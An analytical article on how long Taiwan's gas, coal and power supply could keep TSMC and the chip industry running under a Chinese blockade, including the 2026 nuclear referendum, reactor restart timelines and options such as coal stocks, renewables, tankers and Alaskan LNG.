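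Supplying TSMC's 71 GWh a day from diesel generators instead of the grid would take nearly 1,500 generators of 2 megawatts each. They would burn almost 18 million litres of diesel a day, at about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre. TSMC generated about 25 GWh of its own electricity in 2025, enough for less than eight hours of its worldwide use, and some of that came from solar panels in Arizona.

In July 2026 a committee of Taiwan's legislature discussed a bill that would require large electricity users to install their own generators and storage. At the proposed threshold of 5 megawatts, the bill could cover more than 700 companies, which would have about five years to comply. TrendForce expects the equipment to reduce peak demand and help in emergencies, but not to replace Taipower's supply.

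### Who would get the gas

Taiwan's gas stock could run TSMC for more than two months if nobody else used any. CSIS assumes a stock of about 1,000 million cubic metres for the whole country, not just for Taipower. A cubic metre of gas contains 9,000 kilocalories, or 10.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a gas-fired power station turns about half of that into electricity. The sum is then

1,000 million m³ × 5.23 kWh = 5.2 TWh

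5.2 TWh ÷ 71 GWh a day = about 74 days.

The same gas would last for a shorter time if it supplied the whole chip industry, and shorter still as the industry grew:

| User | Electricity per day | Days from 5.2 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Taiwan, 2025 | 71 GWh | 74 |
| TSMC in 2030, at 15 percent of the national total | 137 GWh | 38 |
| Whole chip industry, 2026 | 142 GWh | 37 |
| Whole chip industry, 2030 | 219 GWh | 24 |
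| Whole chip industry, 2035 | 301 GWh | 17 |

The stock lasts only 11 or 12 days at normal national consumption, so for about the first two months the fabs' survival would depend more on who was allowed to use the gas than on how much Taiwan had. In *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026), Oxford Economics expects the authorities to give the fabs priority over households and less valuable factories at first.

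Keeping the chip factories running would become much harder as the shortage got worse. In CSIS's zero baseline, Taiwan has about 20 percent of its normal electricity supply in week 9. To run normally, the whole chip industry would need 17 percent of Taiwan's normal supply, including 9 percent for TSMC. That would leave about 3 percent for hospitals, water, phones and homes.

The calculation also leaves out the power needed outside a fab to keep it running. The pumps and treatment plants that supply its water need electricity. Nearby suppliers use a lot of it to make nitrogen and other gases for the fab around the clock. The plants that package and test the finished chips need power too. Thousands of engineers have to get to work, and few would keep coming for weeks if their families had no light or running water.

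Supplying the fabs would also depend on keeping the grid stable. Generation has to match demand from second to second, or the frequency drifts and equipment disconnects to prevent damage. A grid with few large power stations running has less inertia to absorb a sudden fault, and solar output changes as clouds pass. TSMC has fabs in Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung, so Taipower would have to keep long stretches of the network stable to supply them. Renewables produce more electricity over a year than TSMC uses, but fabs also need power at night, when solar panels produce none.

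Fabs also burn some gas directly. Natural gas made up 7.1 percent of TSMC's energy use in 2025, or about 2.2 TWh. TSMC does not use it to make chips, but fabs commonly need gas for heating and for destroying exhaust fumes. Reserving all the gas for power stations could therefore stop a fab that still had electricity.

### Other supplies a blockade would stop

Even with full power, the fabs would eventually run out of materials such as helium, which cools wafers during processing and helps engineers find leaks. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war. Taiwanese officials said during the Hormuz closure that companies could also buy it from the United States and Australia, according to The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo As Middle East War Puts Chokeholds*. In a blockade, those shipments would also have to get past China.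 Liquid helium is hard to stockpile because it slowly boils away, and insulated containers can keep it for only five to seven weeks.

Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers. It keeps for only a few months. Fabs also import silicon wafers, very pure chemicals and spare parts, including those for EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML. Stocks of most of these supplies would probably outlast Taiwan's gas, but running out of one chemical can stop a whole production line.

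Finished chips are small and valuable, and usually leave Taiwan by air. Aircraft could also bring in urgent parts and small quantities of chemicals. A blockade that applied only to ships might let chip exports continue as long as the fabs had power. If China also closed the airspace, or airlines lost their insurance, the fabs could have no way to deliver their chips even if they kept working.

### Estimates of the global cost

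The best-known cost estimates model a halt in trade rather than a fuel shortage in Taiwan. In *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue at companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. Rhodium considers the total a minimum because it leaves out sanctions, military action and many indirect effects. In this scenario, chips would not reach customers even if the fabs had electricity. If a fuel shortage stopped the fabs while other trade continued, the relevant figure would be closer to the $1.6 trillion.

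Bloomberg Economics published higher estimates in 2024, of about $5 trillion for a year-long blockade and $10 trillion for a war, or roughly 5 and 10 percent of world output. Its war scenario adds the destruction of Taiwan's economy and a collapse of trade between China and the West. In Bloomberg's model, the blockade reduces Taiwan's output by only about 12 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the island having a fifth of its normal electricity. Rhodium's $2 trillion is the total activity at risk, including company revenue, while Bloomberg's $5 trillion is an estimate of lost economic output, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

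Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argued after the closure of Hormuz that a crisis over Taiwan would hurt Europe and the world economy far more than the war in the Gulf. That is plausible, since buyers can find gas elsewhere at a higher price, but no other supplier could quickly replace Taiwan's advanced chips.

### Gelsinger's warning and the ministry's reply

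In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, said on the *All-In Podcast* that cutting Taiwan's energy supply would do more economic damage than the Great Depression. "When you turn off a fab, it doesn’t come back on for 90 days," he said, according to Benzinga's *Ex-Intel CEO Warns China-Induced Taiwan Blackout Could Trigger a Crisis*. Gelsinger spent years at Intel, a competitor of TSMC, arguing for more chip production in the United States.

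Ninety days is longer than any recovery in the table above, but it is a reasonable guess for an island-wide shutdown and close to the time a wafer takes to become a finished chip. The comparison with the Depression is harder to support, because world output fell by about 15 percent between 1929 and 1932, more than Bloomberg expects even from a war.

Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry said nearly all chip companies had kept operating after the major earthquakes of 1999 and 2024, and that Taiwan had continued to supply chips during the pandemic. It also cited a wider choice of oil and gas suppliers and long-term contracts.

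The 1999 and 2024 earthquakes are weak evidence of how a blockade would affect Taiwan's chip factories. In 2024 the power stayed on, and TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours. The 1999 earthquake cut electricity to the fabs in Hsinchu, and production there stopped for days. The pandemic is also weak evidence, because fuel continued to arrive. Having more fuel suppliers would not help if their ships could not reach Taiwan.

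The ministry also argued that Taipower's operating reserve margin was above 10 percent on 342 days in 2025. That margin compares the generating capacity available on a given day with peak demand. It does not measure how much fuel is in storage, so it could stay above 10 percent until the gas was nearly gone.

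## Nuclear power and other ways to hold out longer

Taiwan ran nuclear reactors from 1978 until May 2025, and on 28 November 2026 its voters backed using them again. A reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, so it could keep running in a blockade long after the gas ran out. Taiwan could also store more gas and coal, build more wind and solar power, strengthen the grid, or secure its own tankers.

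### From the phase-out to the referendum

Nuclear power supplied 52 percent of Taiwan's electricity at its peak in 1985 and about 12 percent in 2016. That year the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won power promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. Taipower would close each of the six working reactors when its 40-year licence ran out, and the new government soon wrote the 2025 deadline into the Electricity Act.

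Voters repealed the deadline in November 2018, but the closures continued. Two months later the economics minister ruled out extensions or restarts, citing "strong public objection", according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). In 2021 voters rejected a proposal to open Lungmen, a mothballed fourth plant.

Maanshan, at the island's southern tip, was the last nuclear plant to close. One of its reactors stopped in July 2024 and the other on 17 May 2025. Days before the second closure, the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), pushed through a legal amendment that lets reactors run for 60 years. Taipower can apply for the extra 20 years even after a licence has expired, so Maanshan's closure did not rule out a restart. In an August 2025 referendum, 74 percent of voters supported restarting the plant, but the proposal failed because yes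 votes must also reach a quarter of all eligible voters.

The government itself then moved towards a restart. In November 2025 the economics ministry accepted Taipower's finding that Maanshan and Kuosheng, a plant near Taipei that closed in 2023, could run again. In March 2026 President Lai Ching-te, Tsai's successor from the same party, backed restarting both, although CSIS notes that some in the DPP objected. Taipower applied to restart Maanshan on 27 March.

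In August the KMT and a smaller ally, the Taiwan People's Party, sent a broader question to the voters. The KMT's first draft mentioned cheap electricity, artificial intelligence and "defence resilience". The final version asked only whether voters supported using nuclear power to revitalise the economy and so end the nuclear-free homeland policy. It passed by 7,434,677 votes to 4,557,768, on a turnout of 62.79 percent, according to 陳 (2026), in *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過*. The vote counts for all four national referendums come from 林燕如 (2026), in *「廢除非核家園」公投通過之後呢？*:

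| Referendum | Yes (millions) | No (millions) | Yes votes as a share of eligible voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, repeal the 2025 deadline | 5.90 | 4.01 | 29.8% | Passed |
| 2021, open Lungmen | 3.81 | 4.26 | 19.2% | Failed |
| August 2025, restart Maanshan | 4.34 | 1.51 | 21.7% | Failed |
| November 2026, end the phase-out policy | 7.43 | 4.56 | 37.2% | Passed |

The proposal passed in 2026, even though its share of valid votes fell from 2025 to 62 percent, because local elections on the same day brought out more than twice as many voters. In ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), the political scientist Wei-hao Huang said the KMT had wanted to use the question to mobilise its supporters and that he had barely seen it in the campaign. Two places voted no: Gongliao, where Lungmen stands, and Lanyu, an island that stores low-level nuclear waste.

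### What the government has to do now

The Referendum Act requires the president or the responsible agency to take the "necessary measures" to carry out a policy that voters approve, and it bars the administration from reversing that policy for two years. As 林承志 (2026) explains in *核電公投通過後呢？*, the act sets no deadline for restarting a reactor. The referendum question also did not name a plant. The Basic Environment Act still requires the government to work towards a nuclear-free homeland. Only the legislature can remove that clause, and the KMT and its ally have the votes to do so. DPP legislator Chen Pei-yu accused them of holding a costly referendum for political gain instead of removing it.

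The cabinet says it will restart reactors only if safety is assured, there is a solution for the waste, and society agrees. On 30 November the DPP's caucus leader, Chuang Jui-hsiung, suggested that the referendum had met the third condition (李宣萱, 2026, *廢除非核家園公投過關*). A day later Premier Cho Jung-tai told the legislature that the result was binding but that he wanted wider agreement before changing the law (黃, 2026, *743萬人讓公投過了然後呢？*). Cho asked whether voters wanted the old reactors back or a large programme of new ones. He also said that Taiwan would have enough electricity until at least 2032, but that forecast is about generating capacity, which would be little help if the fuel stopped arriving.

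The waste condition is open to interpretation. Taiwan plans to open a permanent repository for spent fuel in 2055 but has not chosen a site. If the cabinet insists on a working repository, the old reactors will never restart, because even a 60-year licence for Maanshan's second unit would end in 2045. If storing the fuel in steel and concrete containers beside the plant counts as a solution, the condition is much easier to meet. Few politicians want the repository near their own voters. Before the election, an environmental group asked 44 mayoral and county chief candidates about nuclear facilities. Only 19 replied, and 12 of them, all from the DPP, opposed having a plant or repository in their area, according to 林仁斌's *公投過關，核電不會明天發電* (2026).

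The KMT wants a faster decision. Its chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, said on election night that Taiwan must restart nuclear power "as quickly as possible". In September the party had demanded that Lai apologize for the phase-out, calling nuclear power essential to industry, AI and energy security, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026). Chuang replied that the phase-out had reflected public safety concerns when the DPP adopted it, and that higher demand from AI and chipmaking made a review appropriate.

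Some business leaders made the security argument earlier. Tung Tzu-hsien, an electronics executive who advises Lai on climate policy, backed nuclear power in March 2025 so that Taiwan could keep manufacturing "if war breaks out", according to The Strategist's *Taiwan worsens its vulnerability to a Chinese energy blockade* (2025).

### The safety review

The Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan's regulator, approved the restart plan for Maanshan on 24 September 2026. The approval lets Taipower carry out the plan but does not license it to run the reactors. Taipower still has to assess their ageing parts, radiation issues and resistance to earthquakes, and the commission will check the results on site, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). At the end of November, Taipower had not submitted its main safety report, its report on carrying out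 the plan, or its environmental documents.

The economics minister has said that Maanshan could restart as soon as 2028. The inspections should take 18 months to two years, so they would end between March and September 2028 if they began when the regulator approved the plan. The regulator took six months to review the plan. If it takes as long to review the final reports, Maanshan would restart between late 2028 and early 2029.

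Kuosheng is further behind. Its reactors still hold more than a thousand spent fuel assemblies, and Taipower has to remove some before it can inspect the inside of the reactors. By 12 November, Taipower had moved 174 assemblies into the plant's new dry store and had not filed a restart plan, according to 愛傳媒's *【九合一選舉】743萬票挺廢非核家園！* (2026). CSIS expects Kuosheng to restart around 2030 or later.

In September, 35 anti-nuclear groups said the reviews of Maanshan left too many questions unanswered, including the latest geological risks, the cost of repairs and the amount of new waste, according to 李宣萱's *核三再運轉審查完成* (2026). Geology matters because the Hengchun fault runs close to the plant. After the referendum, the National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform called the question vague and leading, and said the result was no "blank cheque" for nuclear power, according to 劉福全's *核電公投通過* (2026).

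### How much electricity the reactors would add

Maanshan has two reactors of 951 megawatts each. If they ran at full power 90 percent of the time, they would produce

2 × 951 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 15 TWh a year.

Output in 2024 gives a similar figure. Nuclear power supplied 4.7 percent of Taiwan's electricity that year, or about 13 TWh, with one reactor running all year and the other for seven months. At that rate, two reactors would produce about 16 TWh in a full year.

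Fifteen TWh is about 5 percent of the electricity Taiwan uses in 2026, and 4.5 percent of what it is likely to use in 2030. It would cover 58 percent of TSMC's present use in Taiwan, or about a third of its likely use in 2030. Kuosheng has two 985-megawatt reactors and would add about the same amount. Together the two plants would produce roughly 30 TWh a year. Taipower expects the chip industry's consumption to grow by about that much between 2026 and 2030.

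CSIS gives a much lower figure for the two plants, "about 3 TWh", and calls this 10 percent or less of demand in 2030. But 3 TWh would be less than 1 percent of demand, while 30 TWh would be 9 percent, so CSIS probably meant 30.

### Reactors in a blockade

A reactor like those at Maanshan runs for about 18 months between refuellings, and Taipower replaces only part of the fuel each time. A spare load is small enough to store at the plant. Taiwan imports nuclear fuel too, but if it kept one load in reserve, the reactors could run for well over a year under a blockade before fuel ran short.

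Maanshan would also save gas. Generating its 15 TWh a year from gas would take about 2.9 billion cubic metres, or about 26 large tanker loads. If the reactors replaced gas, an 11-day stock would last about 12 days. But electricity demand is growing by 2.5 percent a year, which would absorb Maanshan's output in about two years. Unless Taiwan built fewer gas plants as a result, it could end up burning as much gas as before.

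After the gas and coal ran out, Maanshan's 5 percent would matter far more, because Taiwan would have only about 20 percent of its normal electricity left. It could also be harder to use. The grid would carry an average of about 7 gigawatts, and one Maanshan reactor would supply a seventh of that, so a sudden shutdown could black out the rest of the grid. Taipower would need batteries or other plants ready to replace the lost power, or would have to run the reactors at lower power. The electricity would also have to travel over long transmission lines to reach most of the fabs, which are far to the north.

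Those lines are an easier target than the reactors. China would have little reason to contaminate an island it claims, but it could cut the lines and stop Maanshan's electricity from reaching customers. A reactor also needs electricity to cool its fuel after it shuts down, and depends on diesel generators if the grid fails. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, and all six of its reactors had stopped by September. Nuclear power would therefore help most in a quarantine or a blockade at sea, and much less if China attacked the grid.

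### What the other measures would add

The earlier calculation of fuel stocks gives a rough comparison of the options. If Taiwan halved its normal electricity use from the first day of a blockade, its present gas and coal would last about 51 days. Each row below changes only one part of this scenario.

| Change | Earliest date | Days until gas and coal run out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Now | 51 |
| Gas stock of 14 days | 2027 | 55 |
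| Maanshan running | 2028 | 59 |
| Maanshan and Kuosheng running | About 2030 | 70 |
| Gas stock of 30 days | Early to mid-2030s | 76 |
| Coal stock of 80 days | No plan announced | 89 |
| Renewables at 30 percent | 2030 target | 95 |

#### More gas storage

CPC and Taipower are working to triple terminal and storage capacity, according to CSIS. But the legal minimum stock is rising only from 11 days of average use to 14. Chen Jong-shun, a researcher at a Taiwanese economic institute, told Domino Theory that an 11-day stock would last only about seven days in summer. By the same ratio, a 14-day stock would last about nine.

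In an opinion article in the Taipei Times, Jonathan Walberg and Ethan Connell call for at least 30 days of gas storage. Taiwan would need about 17 more large tanks to reach that at today's consumption, and more as it adds gas-fired power stations. Chen says local opposition is the biggest obstacle to new terminals. Construction takes six to eight years, so a project that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

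#### Coal

Doubling the coal stock would do more than any nuclear restart in the table, and probably sooner. Taipower burns about 59,000 tonnes a day, so another 40 days' worth would be about 2.4 million tonnes. Even at $150 a tonne, that would cost about $360 million. Taipower would also need land to store the coal and a way to keep it from catching fire. Lu Tsaiying, an energy specialist at DSET, told The Strategist in 2025 that the government was increasing its strategic coal reserves, but she didn't say by how much.

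She also expected the government to turn retired coal plants into emergency backup. The existing units at Hsinta, with 2.1 gigawatts of capacity, could produce about as much electricity as Maanshan. Running them would give Taiwan more electricity once the gas ran out, but it would also use up the coal faster, so they make most sense with a bigger coal stockpile. The plants would cause little pollution in normal times, but Taipower would still have to pay for maintenance and trained crews. It would also be awkward for the government to buy more coal while promising to phase it down.

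#### Wind and solar

Every five percentage points of renewables add about as much electricity as Maanshan, and a blockade cannot cut off sunlight or wind. But to reach 30 percent in 2030, Taiwan would have to produce about 100 TWh from renewables, roughly 60 TWh more than in 2025. That increase is about four times Maanshan's output. Chen says Taiwan has missed its renewable generation targets in each of the past eight years. It has built only half of its planned 12 gigawatts of ground-mounted solar, according to 報新聞's *公投第22案11/28投票 廢除非核家園怎麼投？* (2026). On 1 December the premier also ruled out more solar panels on reservoirs.

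Chia-Wei Chao, research director of the Taiwan Climate Action Network, thinks that renewables and rationing could keep Taiwan going for a year. He adds 14 days of gas and 40 days of coal to 70 TWh of renewable electricity, for a total of about 90 TWh, or a third of normal annual use. His estimate assumes that Taiwan roughly doubles its renewable output by 2027, which no longer looks achievable. He would cut industry's electricity by at least 80 percent. Industry normally uses 55 percent of Taiwan's electricity, so it would be left with at most 11 percent of the normal total. The chip industry alone uses 17 percent, so some fabs would have to close even if all other factories shut down.

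Renewable operators also increasingly rely on wireless links to Taipower, and these links could fail in a conflict. Rooftop panels with their own batteries can keep a clinic or a phone mast running when the grid is down, but they are far too small to power a fab.

#### A stronger grid

A stronger grid adds no fuel, so it would not lengthen any of the times in the table. It would matter if China attacked power stations and substations, since faster repairs made a large difference in the CSIS games. In March 2022 an accident at one power station cut electricity to more than 5 million homes. Taipower began a ten-year, NT$564.5 billion programme that year to make the grid less centralised. Walberg and Connell also want fuel depots, terminals and power stations protected, with spending comparable to that on air defence. Spare transformers would be a sensible early purchase, because large ones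 can take years to replace.

#### Tankers

Chartering tankers would give Taiwan little protection if the contracts let owners refuse to enter a war zone. Taiwan would do better to own ships, register them under its own flag and train crews. If a tanker could make the round trip from Japan in a week, five would carry Taiwan's normal gas supply, and two or three would carry half. Taiwan would also need spare tankers to replace any it lost, and Japanese terminals that could reload the gas.

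A new LNG tanker costs roughly $250 million and takes about three years to build. In 2026 the interior ministry, the navy and the coast guard organised Taiwan's first joint exercise in escorting fuel tankers through a blockade. Walberg and Connell also urge Washington to plan for putting tankers under the American flag, as it did with Kuwaiti ships in 1987.

### American gas

Taiwan wants to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10 percent in 2025 to 25 percent by 2029. The purchases help reduce Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States, and they would have made the loss of Qatari gas in 2026 easier to handle. CPC plans to invest up to $4.4 billion in the Alaska project, according to Focus Taiwan's *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project* (2026). President Trump said Taiwan would buy 30 percent of the project's output, while the Taiwanese government said talks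 were still progressing, according to Gulf Times' *Taiwan cites progress on Alaska LNG* (2026).

The economics ministry argues that Alaskan gas can reach Taiwan directly across the Pacific, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). But the tankers would have to sail around the island to reach the terminals on the side facing China. Walberg and Connell suggest building import capacity on the east coast. Terminals there would be less exposed, but Taiwan would need a pipeline around or through its central mountains to supply the main power stations, and the Chinese navy also operates east of the island.

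Buying American gas might give Washington more reason to keep the sea route open. But that would be a weak guarantee, because the gas usually travels on ships from other countries and American exporters could sell it elsewhere. Taiwan could buy about 17 new LNG tankers with the $4.4 billion it may invest in Alaska.
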